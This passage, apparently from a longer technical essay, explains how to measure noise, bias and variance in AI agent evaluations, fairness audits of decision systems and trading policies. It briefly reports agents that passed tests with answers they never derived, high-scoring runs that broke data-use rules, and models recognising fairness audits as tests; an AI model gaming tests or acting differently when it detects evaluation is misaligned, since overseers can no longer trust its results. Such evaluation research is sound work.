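The rows differ partly because some tasks are harder, and partly because tasks are more likely to fall into the middle class when they are run more times. An agent with a 90% chance of solving a task will pass all three of three runs 73% of the time, but all ten of ten runs only 35% of the time. Five successes in five runs are weak evidence of reliability, since an agent that succeeds only 55% of the time would still get that result one time in twenty.

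### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures summarise repeated runs. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If c of m recorded runs succeeded, the estimates for one task are:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a. Suppose an agent solves a task in seven of ten runs, and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three runs. Only one choice contains three failures, and 35 contain three successes, so pass@3 is 0.992 and pass^3 is 0.292. (Cubing the success rate of 0.7 would give 0.343, but that method is too high on average because chance errors in the rate do not cancel out when cubed.)

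The relevant measure depends on how people use the agent. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several attempts and keep one that works. A company whose agent issues refunds all day needs pass^k, because customers will notice every failure.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on 500 software repairs. One agent, based on the model DeepSWE-preview, had a pass@1 (the average success rate of a single run) of 34.4%, a pass@5 (the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds) of 52.9% and a pass^5 (the chance that all five succeed) of 15.5%. If every repair had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 would be 0.5%. If the agent always solved some repairs and never solved the others, both would be 34.4%. The actual figures lie between these two cases, so the agent's results depend both on the repair and on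 the run.

### Splitting the variance

Let p be the probability that the agent solves a given task, and P the average of p over all tasks. The variance of a single pass/fail result then has two parts:

P(1 − P) = variance of p between tasks + average of p(1 − p)

Variance can be split the same way for tests that give partial credit. For Sonnet 4.6 on the 87 tasks, Sediqin and colleagues found a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them, so 78% of the variation came from differences between tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses this share, called the intraclass correlation, to measure how stable an agent's results are. Some tasks varied much more across runs than others. The median task's score had a standard deviation of only 0.007, compared with 0.350 for the tasks that Sediqin and colleagues classed as unstable.

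Between-task variance is not the same as bias. An agent that fails every task has no variance of either kind, and all its error is bias. In general:

average bias² = (1 − P)² + variance of p between tasks

The 78% therefore measures how well one run reflects the agent's usual score on a task, not the share of the agent's failures that are systematic.

To find that share, an auditor has to estimate p from a limited number of runs, so the result needs Kohavi and Wolpert's correction. Without it, the plain estimate of squared bias from k runs is too high by the variance divided by k, or p(1 − p)/k, on average:

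| Success probability | True bias² | Average estimate, 5 runs | Average estimate, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.013 |
| 0.7 | 0.090 | 0.132 | 0.097 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.300 | 0.258 |

With five runs, the plain estimate nearly triples the squared bias on a task that the agent solves 90% of the time. Counting pairs of runs avoids the problem. If f of k runs fail, the corrected squared bias is the share of pairs in which both runs fail:

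bias² = f(f − 1) / (k(k − 1))

The rest of the failure rate is variance.

The correction raises the share of GLM-5.1's error that comes from variance from 37% with the plain formulas to 47%. Of the 32 cases, 15 passed all five runs, 4 passed four, 4 passed three, 5 passed two, 3 passed one and 1 passed none, for an overall failure rate of 27.5%. The corrected share is the error-incoherence from the previous section, so a second run would correct almost half of the agent's failures. The same calculation on Lee's counts gives only 10%, because most of those failures come from tasks the model never solved.

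Whether a task is classed as stable or unstable can change when someone repeats the experiment. Sediqin and colleagues called a task unstable if its five scores fell into more than one of three bands (pass, partial and fail). For Sonnet 4.6, 25% of the 87 tasks were unstable. In a separate set of runs on 50 of the same tasks, 46% (23) were unstable, whereas a random selection of 50 would have contained about 13. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, and conditions may have changed between the two sets of runs.

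### One task, 52 times

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied a single task in much more depth. An agent receives a working program that predicts which US flights will leave late, and has to improve it. The score is the probability that the finished program ranks a late flight above one that left on time. The original program scores 0.715. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of agent software and model 52 times each.

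Among runs that followed the rules, the typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the average scores of the best and worst pairings. In comparisons of two pairings on the same model, with three runs of each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Detecting the largest differences observed between agents on the same model would take an estimated 39 to 113 runs of each agent. Every run that followed the rules improved on the original program, so a pass/fail test would have missed this variation.

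The variation is useful to someone who can check the finished work before using it. Keeping the best of three acceptable programs raised the median score by 0.0081, nearly as much as the 0.0091 gained by switching to a larger model. But ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on data use, including the seven with the highest scores. An operator who kept the highest-scoring program without checking it would risk choosing one that broke the rules.

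### Temperature zero

At temperature zero, a language model always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), so identical requests should produce identical answers, but in practice they often don't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a Qwen model gave 80 different answers when it received the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

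The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0 instead of 0.1. Servers process several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. When the engineers fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the fix raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds in a speed test on a smaller model. Server load doesn't affect which answer is right, so this variation counts as choice noise even though nothing draws a random number.

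Small differences between runs can grow over a long task. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs at temperature zero that matched for 93 tokens and then diverged in a minor choice of words. One run then searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and completed the repair. In ten evaluations at temperature zero, one agent completed from 19.8% to 25.2% of the repairs.

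Lowering the temperature can also make an agent worse. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the repairs at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero. With different agent software, the same change lowered its score from 34.4% to 19.2%. If we treat temperature zero as the greedy version, removing the choice noise changed the score by about −11 points in the first case and −15 in the second. For another model, Devstral-2, the difference was too small to detect. Always taking the most likely next token can lead to a plan that the model would rarely produce as a whole, so these results do not show that DeepSWE-preview assigns higher probability to bad plans.

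### Environments, instructions and graders

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested several sources of variation separately, first by setting the temperature to zero and removing the effect of server load. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose for two small models, from 12.5% to 18.0% and from 15.2% to 20.5%, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a third. All three models still solved some tasks in one run and failed them in another. Since the text generation was fixed, these differences probably came from the computer the agent was using, for example a window that took longer to open.

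After cosmetic changes to the desktop that did not affect the task, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's share fell by a smaller amount that could be chance, and Kimi K2.5's hardly changed. An auditor who repeats a task on an identical computer each time will miss this sensitivity.

Unclear instructions had a larger effect for some models. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to state what the test would check, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi. These gains are larger than better wording alone would bring in normal use, because an ordinary user could not consult the test's code. Ambiguity can also cause consistent failure. If "save the report" could mean a PDF or a text file, and the test accepts only the PDF,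 an agent that always saves a text file will never pass.

Even with clear instructions, an agent may choose a sound plan in one run and a fragile one in the next. To reduce this variation, researchers in one study gave the agent guidance based on earlier successes and failures. After two rounds, GPT-5 solved 65.1% of tasks in all three runs, up from 57.6%, and Kimi improved by about four points. Claude got slightly worse, so a plan that worked before is not always a reliable guide.

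The grader can vary too. Sediqin and colleagues ran their grading programs five times on the same saved work and got the same verdict every time on all 108 tasks in their full set. In the flight-delay task, scoring noise was about one-twentieth of the variation between runs. Language models are less dependable graders. Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same work by agents based on those two models. The judges chose different winners in 23% of comparisons, and in most of those cases each chose the agent from its own model family. An auditor can measure this variation by grading one saved run several times, with more than one judge.

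### Departures from the usual tools

Lee compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task, which holds both ability and difficulty constant. For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. The similarity between a run and this list is the number of tools in both divided by the number in either. A run that uses three of four listed tools and one other has a similarity of 3/5, or 0.6. The measure does not depend on the order in which the agent used the tools.

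Across 488 model-task pairs with mixed results, similarity was 0.060 higher on average in successful runs. The difference was too small to detect in the first half of a run and became clear only near the end. Using an unlisted tool also raised by 22.7 percentage points the chance that the next tool would be unlisted. The late appearance of the difference in similarity is compatible with Bjarnason and colleagues' finding that runs diverge almost immediately, because a difference in wording may take many steps to affect the choice of tools.

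Lee concludes that departures from the usual tools cause failures. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the two go together. An agent that has already made a mistake may turn to unusual tools to repair the damage, in which case the departure is a symptom. The difference appears late, which fits that explanation too. Lee acknowledges that something unobserved could affect both tool use and success, and proposes an experiment that would steer some runs back towards the usual tools. Lee also estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest similarity, three quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. That estimate comes from a statistical model, and nobody has yet tried the restarts.

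### Inability and wrong objectives

An agent that cannot do a task and an agent that pursues a different goal may both fail every time, and a pass/fail record does not distinguish them. In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 106 long tasks in real business software. Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 3.8% of them but earned 43.9% of the points available for intermediate results. Shi and colleagues attribute the failures to poor planning, losing track of earlier steps and failing to recover from errors. The partial credit supports that view, since an agent with an unrelated goal would have had little reason to make that much progress.

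Choice noise can also look like inability on a long task. Suppose a task has 20 checks, and an agent has an independent 85% chance of passing each one. It will pass all 20 in only 4% of runs, and it has an 82% chance of failing five runs in a row. After five such failures, an auditor who records only the final result would class the task as "never solved", even though the agent usually passes any given check.

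Lee interprets failure on every run as a lack of capability, which is a reasonable first guess but hard to establish with three runs. An agent with a 30% chance of success will fail all three about a third of the time. Repeated failures also don't mean that the agent behaves the same way each time. In Lee's data, tool use varied almost as much between runs when all of them failed as when results were mixed.

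Some failures come from outside the model. Kimi K2.6 ranked last in AgentLens, but reviews of its runs traced most of the trouble to a fault at its hosting provider that garbled its tool calls. On the business tasks in SaaS-Bench, it earned 34.1% of the available points, close to GPT-5.4's 37.0%.

An agent with the wrong objective can also pass. Sediqin and colleagues found no evidence that the agent had worked out its answer in 10 of 21 passing runs by GPT-5.6 Sol and 1 of 22 by Claude Opus 5. In most of these runs, the agent had written down a correct value that appeared in none of its calculations or sources. This does not prove that the agents intended to cheat, but an agent that aims only to satisfy the test could pass every time and never enter the "always failed" class.

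An auditor has to change the conditions to distinguish inability from a wrong objective. If an agent succeeds after receiving a hint or a missing tool, it probably lacked information or ability. A wrong objective is more likely if the agent has shown all the necessary skills on similar tasks but keeps producing the same unwanted result. The OSWorld experiments included such a test, in which agents could retry a task up to five times after a failure. When a simulated user said only that the attempt had failed, Kimi K2.5 solved 49.6% of tasks in all three runs. When the user also explained what was wrong, it solved 63.4%, so missing information accounted for many of the remaining failures.

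## Audits of systems that decide about people, 2016 to 2026

In an office with fifty loan officers, each officer applies their own policy, and applicants are assigned to an officer by chance. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016), in *Noise*, describe a financial firm whose customer accidentally sent the same application to two of its offices. The quotes were so different that the customer went to a competitor. To find out how common such differences are, Kahneman and colleagues ran "noise audits" at two financial companies.

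Managers at two companies wrote a few realistic case files. On a single day, about 70 employees at one company and 50 at the other put a dollar amount on two to four files each, without knowing that the study was about consistency. The noise index is the difference between two employees' amounts for the same file as a percentage of their average, so $600 and $1,000 give 50%. The index averaged 48% at the first company and 60% at the second, while executives had expected 5% to 10%. Employees with five or more years in the job disagreed about as much as the rest.

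An audit at an insurance company gave similar results. *The ironically quiet threat plaguing organizations* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports a median difference of 55% between underwriters who priced the same policy and 43% between adjusters who settled the same claim. The researchers also asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected, and the median answer was 10%, according to *How noisy is your company* (strategy+business).

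None of these audits needed correct answers, though an audit can't measure bias without them. Not needing them is a major practical advantage, because a loan officer may wait years to learn whether an approved loan was a good one and almost never learns what happened to a refused applicant.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein developed the idea in a 2021 book. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, summarise its main formulas:

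mean squared error = bias² + noise²

noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise is the consistent difference between judges, such as when one underwriter quotes higher than another on everything. Pattern noise is the variation in how judges respond to particular cases. It includes occasion noise, which comes from temporary influences such as fatigue.

Suppose the right premium for each of two files is 100, and two underwriters give these average quotes:

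| | File X | File Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 114 | 108 |
| Ben | 96 | 102 |

The overall average quote is 105, so the bias is 5. Ann averages 6 above that and Ben 6 below, so the level noise is 6. Ann is 3 higher than her usual level on X and 3 lower on Y, while Ben does the opposite, so the stable part of the pattern noise is 3. On any given day, each quote is also 4 higher or lower than the underwriter's average for X or Y, so the occasion noise is 4. The mean squared error is the sum of the squares, 25 + 36 + 9 + 16 = 86.

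In the 2016 audits, nobody priced the same file twice, so the results cannot separate occasion noise from the rest of the pattern noise. Kahneman and colleagues cite one of the studies that have asked the same person twice, in which software developers' estimates of how long a task would take differed by 71% on average between two days.

### One model in place of many judges

According to MIT Sloan, Kahneman told a conference in 2018 that "the big advantage that algorithms have over humans is that they don't have noise." This is true of a fixed formula. Level noise and stable pattern noise are differences between judges, so neither can exist when one model makes every decision, but the errors behind them can remain. If the insurer replaces both underwriters with a program that reproduces Ann's average quotes, noise falls to zero but the mean squared error rises from 86 to 130. Customers who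 had an even chance of getting Ann or Ben now all get Ann's average quotes, so her habits become systematic error. A program that reproduces Ben's average quotes would have an error of 10, and one that quotes the average of the two would have an error of 25.

Kahneman and Sibony warn in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise* that algorithms trained on biased human judgments may introduce systematic bias. They recommend correcting the algorithms rather than abandoning them.

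Occasion noise can remain with a single model, because language models usually sample their answers and server load can change the result. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical agent ten times on each of sixteen invented patients and compared every pair of runs for each patient on six yes-or-no decisions. The paired answers differed in 8.7% of the comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled drug. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, with no clear relation to the model's size or maker.

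The high rate for controlled drugs may be partly due to the instructions, which did not specify when to advise caution. Adding criteria might reduce that variation more than any change to the model.

### Differences between groups

A system can make more mistakes about one group than another for several reasons. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) built on Domingos's formula to split the difference between two groups' error rates into differences in bias, variance and noise. Noise here means the irreducible noise in the earlier formulas. The figures below are invented.

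| Percentage points of error | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Bias | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Variance | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 16 | 23 | 7 |

Most of the gap comes from variance: models trained on different samples disagree more about group B. More training data about that group would probably reduce it. If the main source were bias, a different kind of model might help, and if it were noise, developers would need more informative variables. Chen and colleagues argue that when a gap comes from small samples or missing variables, collecting data is better than forcing the model to equalise its error rates, which can make it worse for the group it serves well.

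In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper and colleagues (2024) measured the same kind of variance for each person. They trained many models on random resamples of a data set and computed self-consistency, the share of pairs of models that agree about a person. The repeated-choice experiments use the same measure, but compare repeated answers instead of retrained models. For some people the models split so evenly that the decision was effectively arbitrary. Cooper and colleagues then combined the models into a system that gives no answer when agreement is low. Once they accounted for arbitrariness, predictions on most of the standard data sets for research on fair classification were close to fair, even without methods designed to make them fairer.

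As with the reminder system that a company trained ten times, the deployed model gives each person the same decision every time, so this variance is not choice noise. When the model declines to answer, someone else has to decide, and an auditor should check whether those cases come mostly from one group.

### What a name swap measures

A common test for discrimination changes only the name or sex in a file and counts how often the decision changes. If the system chooses partly at random, some decisions would have changed anyway. Let p be the probability of approval under one name and q the probability under the other. The two versions of the file disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), while identical reruns disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) under the first name and 2q(1 − q) under the second. A little algebra then gives the formula that Bellibatlu and colleagues use:

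disagreement after the swap = average disagreement between reruns + (p − q)²

Suppose repeated decisions on identical files differ 12% of the time, averaged over both names, and decisions on files that differ only in the name differ 14% of the time. Most of that 14% would have occurred without the name swap. The difference of 0.02 is the average *squared* change in the probability of approval, so it should not be reported as an effect of 2 percentage points. If the change is the same on every file, it is the square root of 0.02, or about 14 points, as when the approval rate is 0% under one name and 14% under the other. If the name instead changes 2% of files from certain rejection to certain approval, or the reverse, and has no effect on the rest, the average change is 2 points.

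Measuring reruns under only one name can hide an effect completely. If swapping the name raises approval from 70% to 90%, decisions under the two names disagree 34% of the time. Reruns under the original name disagree 42% of the time, so the swap seems to make decisions more stable.

Counting disagreements also ignores their direction. Suppose an office runs 1,000 files once under each name and gets different decisions on 140. If 90 of these favour the first name and 50 the second, the first name has an advantage of 4 percentage points. Chance would produce a split this uneven in about one audit in a thousand. McNemar's test calculates this probability and needs only one run per name. It can still miss effects that favour one name on some files and the other name on others.

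The baseline can account for almost all of an audit's result. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they only paraphrased a sentence, it changed 14.1%. When they reanalysed an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and to writing style, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. With the same method, they still found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

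A paraphrase is a stricter baseline than a rerun because it also includes the model's sensitivity to wording. A rerun is enough to show that changing the name has some effect, but showing that the effect is larger than that of a trivial edit requires a paraphrase.

Other recent medical audits include a noise baseline in their design. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), which tests for gender bias in emergency triage, ran each of 500 cases twice, unchanged, at temperature zero. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports the smallest effect it could have detected and uses the same random seed for both versions of each case. Sharing a seed can remove much of the noise. If a system approves when a random number falls below 0.60 under one name and below 0.64 under the other, the two decisions differ 47% of the time with separate draws and 4% with a shared draw. The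 benefit is smaller for long answers, because the two texts soon diverge and the same random numbers then apply to different words.

### Details that should not matter

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients to five models, changing only the names in the files. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. To check the method, they planted artificial differences in the triage rankings. They estimated a planted difference of 0.50 at 0.48 and one of 0.10 at 0.08, but the margin of error for the smaller one included zero, so the audit could have missed a small real difference.

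In the rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions, an effect about as large as any demographic effect Vohra and Ravikiran measured, or larger. The models always treated candidates with identical files as tied, and when asked what such a request was for, they usually called it a test of fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore hid the comparison among files of differing quality, and the models rarely recognised this version as a test.

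Option order had a much larger effect in a study of models that return a choice and its probability instead of text. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) collected 1,638,000 decisions on three sets of questions about social stereotypes. Its protocol swaps the order of the options or sentences, repeats the run and reads the probabilities as well as the final choice. Repeating a run with the cases shuffled changed 0.52% of decisions, while swapping two answer options changed between 0% and 72.6%, depending on the model and the topic. An auditor who only repeated identical questions would have concluded that all the models were highly consistent.

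In one task, models had to say whether the first of two sentences was more stereotypical than the second. One model answered yes nearly every time, so it was right almost always when the more stereotypical sentence came first and almost never when it came second. Its average over both orders was close to one half because its answer hardly depended on the sentences, and is not evidence of neutrality. With its reasoning switched off, the same model showed a preference.

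A model's probabilities can reveal a tendency that does not show in its choices. The commercial model Jev declined to pick a person on 99.5% of questions where the text did not settle the answer. When asked whether a judge or a line cook spoke proper English, it assigned a probability of 0.64 to declining, 0.36 to the judge and 0 to the cook, so an audit of its choices would have found no error on that question. Probabilities also register changes too small to alter a choice, such as a fall from 0.95 to 0.85. Yang and colleagues found that measures based on probabilities detected effects far more readily than counts of changed answers.

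The protocol does not swap demographic details, but an auditor could easily add a name swap. If the system samples its decisions from the reported probabilities, the difference between the probabilities for the two names is the effect of the name on that file, with no rerun noise to subtract.

### Noisy text and apparent bias

Auditors increasingly use language models to label text as biased or neutral, and random errors in the text can push those labels in one direction. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took 3,822 answers to questions such as which of two employees on a double shift lacked stamina. Four models judged whether each answer pointed to one person, the other or neither. The researchers then added typing errors to about 30% of the words and had the models judge the answers again.

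| Judge | Neutral to biased | Biased to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

Llama had called 55% of the clean answers neutral, so a larger number of neutral answers cannot explain a ratio of 120 to 1. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge can pick a name from a surviving fragment of a passage but needs the whole passage to classify it as neutral. Of the four judges, only GPT-5.4 showed no significant imbalance.

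"Biased" here means only that the judge picked one of the two people. The researchers did not check whether the choice matched a stereotype. The result is still a warning for comparisons between groups, because if one group's messages contain more typing errors, a fragile judge could report more bias in them even when the content is the same. Averaging over many messages would make the estimate of that false difference more precise but would not remove it.

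### An audit step by step

If a city uses a language model to approve or refuse hardship grants, an auditor must first get the city to say what a right decision is, which can be hard. In Poland, disability boards decide whether a person needs constant or long-term care to meet "basic life needs". In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) gave invented cases to 35 experts and seven language models. The models and the physicians approved support less often than the psychologists did. They mostly took basic needs to mean survival and self-care, leaving out communication and social life. Whether the models' refusals count as systematic errors therefore depends on whose reading of "basic life needs" is legally correct, which rerunning the models cannot determine.

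Once the city has settled the objective, several caseworkers should independently make a reference decision on each sampled file. Wahid and colleagues point out that open discussion at hospital tumour boards can spread one person's error to the rest. The caseworkers can discuss their disagreements after they have decided. If they remain divided on a file, the auditor should report it separately so that their disagreement does not count as the model's bias.

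The files should be a random sample of those the system actually receives, plus extra files from small groups, which are weighted down in the totals. Adding files is usually better than adding runs. With an error rate of 18%, of which 5 points are variance, ten runs on each of 400 files give a margin of error of about 3.1 points. Two runs on each of 2,000 files use the same number of queries and give a margin of 1.5 points. However, the extra files need reference decisions, which take staff time, so a small office may have to accept the wider margin.

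Each run should start in a fresh session at the temperature the city uses. The auditor repeats the runs with changed names, using several names for each group because a single name may also suggest age or social class. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend mixing the different versions in random order, so that a change in the service during the audit does not look like an effect of the name. They also recommend separate results for each type of decision. Changes of wording and order should be tested separately so that the auditor can tell which change had an effect.

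Suppose the two runs with the original names are both right on 77% of the 2,000 files, both wrong on 13%, and split on 10%. The squared bias is 13 points, with a margin of error of 1.5 points. The variance is half the share of split cases, or 5 points, with a margin of 0.7 points. Counting pairs this way avoids overestimating squared bias when there are few runs. The margins must treat the file as the unit, since two runs on the same file are not independent cases. If a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong approval, the auditor should also weight each error by its harm and compare the current policy with its greedy version to measure the harm due to noise.

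The choice of remedy depends on whether the system usually decides correctly on the 200 files where the two runs gave different results, and two runs are too few to tell. Ten more runs on those files would help, provided the auditor excludes the original two, which were used to select the files.

| Finding | Remedy to try |
|---|---|
| Decisions vary but are usually right | Average several runs or lower the temperature |
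| Decisions vary and are usually wrong | Correct the data, instructions or training before reducing the noise |
| The same wrong decision every time | Change the training or the data, or supply missing information |
| Decisions fit the training target but not the city's aim | Change the target |
| Decisions depend on the order of the options | Average over orders, or use a model that ignores order |
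| Retrained models disagree about a person | Collect more data, combine models or refer the case to a person |
| Caseworkers disagree with one another | Clarify the rule |

Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) show why the choice of prediction target should be treated as a separate source of error. They studied an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick White patients because it predicted the cost of care, and less money had been spent on Black patients with the same needs. Rerunning the algorithm would not have revealed this error, since the scores would have been the same each time, and training it on more data of the same kind would not have corrected it.

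Reducing noise has limits too. When the answers are probabilities, as in the exam experiment described earlier, averaging divides the variance by the number of runs, but majority votes on close cases need many runs to stabilize. In the clinical study by Bellibatlu and colleagues, taking the majority of five runs removed only 39% of the disagreement between runs. Setting the temperature to zero removed all of it for three of the four models run on the researchers' own computer, but answers from a model on a commercial server still differed in 2.3% of comparisons.

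### Losing every time

Suppose five lenders independently use a noisy system that approves an applicant 40% of the time. The applicant has a 92% chance of at least one approval. If all five switch to the greedy version, that chance falls to zero. This is an improvement if the applicant should be refused, but if the refusal is a mistake, asking for another decision no longer helps.

Small differences between groups can grow in the same way. Suppose a system approves otherwise identical applicants 52% of the time under one name and 48% under another. Taking the majority vote of 25 runs changes these rates to about 58% and 42%. At temperature zero, the system always makes the more likely decision, so it approves everyone with the first name and refuses everyone with the second. An audit at temperature zero would therefore overstate the disparity in a system that samples its decisions. If the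 operator later removes the randomness, the disparity will be larger than an audit of the sampled decisions would suggest.

An operator can avoid this by removing randomness only from clear cases. Close cases can go to a person or a separately developed model. Where places are scarce and claims are nearly equal, they can instead go to an open lottery. The auditor should repeat the name swap after any such change, because the new procedure is a different policy.

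### Cases that the policy brings about

A fixed test set measures how a policy handles the cases in that set, but using the policy changes which cases arrive. Suppose a lender's model is wrong on 2% of ordinary applications and 20% of applications from people with little credit history. If people with little credit history make up 5% of the test set, the overall error rate is 2.9%. Word then spreads that the lender is generous to them, and their share of applications rises to 30%. The error rate on incoming applications is now 7.4%, although the model has not changed and its error rate on the old test is still 2.9%.

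The lender's own records are also an unreliable test, because they contain repayments only from people it approved. If the model wrongly refuses a certain kind of applicant, the lender never sees the repayments that would reveal the mistake. One solution is to approve a small random share of the applicants the model would refuse. If the lender approves 200 out of 10,000 such applicants, each represents 50, and the lender can use their repayments to estimate how many refusals were mistakes. Some of these loans will fail, as is usual with exploration.

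Correcting a known bias can also shift the error to something the test does not measure. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) studied this in reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training. Reward models often give higher scores to long answers, so the researchers added a penalty for length. The trained model's answers became shorter, as intended, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change.

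Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can reliably show whether a correction removed a bias, moved it to another feature, or went too far, even if the score uses the true reward. The fixed answers predate the correction, while the new errors appear only in answers the model produces after training on the corrected reward. Testing those new answers, and measuring features such as confidence and flattery as well as length, does distinguish the three outcomes. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed reported the evidence needed to do this.

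The city should repeat its audit after every change to the model, using grant applications that arrived after the change. The sample should include some refusals that nobody appealed, because reviewing only appeals would miss people who accepted a wrong decision.

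## Audits of automated trading policies, 2026

Market prices are public, so a trading firm can usually learn what it would have earned on a trade it passed up, whereas a lender usually cannot learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Trading programs also make and log many decisions, so an auditor has a long record of what each decision cost and what the alternatives would have cost. Large orders are an exception because they move the price, so the record does not show what a different order would have cost.

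Aldridge (2026), in *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies*, proposes auditing automated trading programs by measuring how their decisions vary with costs, which requires only the programs' inputs and outputs. For 100 assets over a 252-day trading year, the calculation takes about 2.5 million arithmetic operations, which is trivial for a computer. The formula divides regret into a covariance and a bias term, a different division from the one between choice noise and systematic error, despite the resemblance.

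### Regret as a covariance

Suppose a fund buys a block of shares every day through one of two venues. Venue A charges 2 cents a share on calm days and 6 cents on busy days. Calm and busy days are equally common. Venue B always charges 5 cents. The best fixed decision is to use A every day, at an average cost of 4 cents a share.

Let z be the share of the order that goes to A, and let c be the extra cost of A over B, which is −3 on calm days and 1 on busy days. Write c̄ and z̄ for their averages. By the definition of covariance, the average of c · z is c̄ · z̄ + Cov(c, z). The best fixed decision, z\*, has an average extra cost of c̄ · z\*. Subtracting one from the other gives:

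regret = Cov(c, z) + c̄ · (z̄ − z\*)

The second term is the average cost multiplied by the policy's average departure from the best fixed decision. With many assets, c and z are lists of numbers, and the products are added up over the assets.

| Policy | Average cost | Covariance | Bias term | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | 5.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 4.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
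| Half of every order to each venue | 4.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A on busy days, B on calm days | 5.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| A on calm days, B on busy days | 3.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The last policy has negative regret because it responds to the day's costs and the benchmark does not. If the program can distinguish calm days from busy ones, the last policy is the best policy as defined so far, and every regret in the table should be 0.5 higher.

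The formula assumes that costs are proportional to the size of the decision and that the program's own trades do not change them. Aldridge also gives a shorter version, in which regret equals the covariance alone. This requires costs drawn independently from the same distribution each day and a policy whose average decision is the best fixed decision. When one fixed decision is strictly the best, a policy can match it on average only by always making that decision. For example, the fund's average use of venue A can be 100% only if it always uses A, and then both the covariance and the regret are zero. The shorter version can therefore give a nonzero regret only when several decisions tie for best, as they do if every average cost is zero.

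The identity started as a claim about the value of information. In *Regret Equals Covariance*, Aldridge (2026) defined regret as the loss from acting on average costs instead of actual ones, and claimed that for linear problems with continuously distributed costs it equals, up to sign, the covariance between costs and the fully informed decision. A later revision withdrew the claim and gave a counterexample. The two quantities also differ in the simpler case of the two venues, where knowing each day's costs would save the fund 0.5 cents but the covariance of the informed policy is −1. *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance* (2026) proves that the magnitude of the covariance is at least the value of information, and exactly twice that value when the best decision changes linearly with cost.

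### The coin toss

If the fund's program scores A slightly above B but has a very high temperature, its choice is practically a coin toss. Its greedy version always uses A, so the whole loss of 0.5 is noise cost. The formula puts all of this loss in the bias term because a coin toss is unrelated to the day's costs. The formula also puts the loss from always using B, which is systematic error, in the bias term.

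The program that uses A on busy days has no randomness, yet two thirds of its regret is covariance. A program that splits every order in half has the same figures as the coin toss, although it does the same thing every day.

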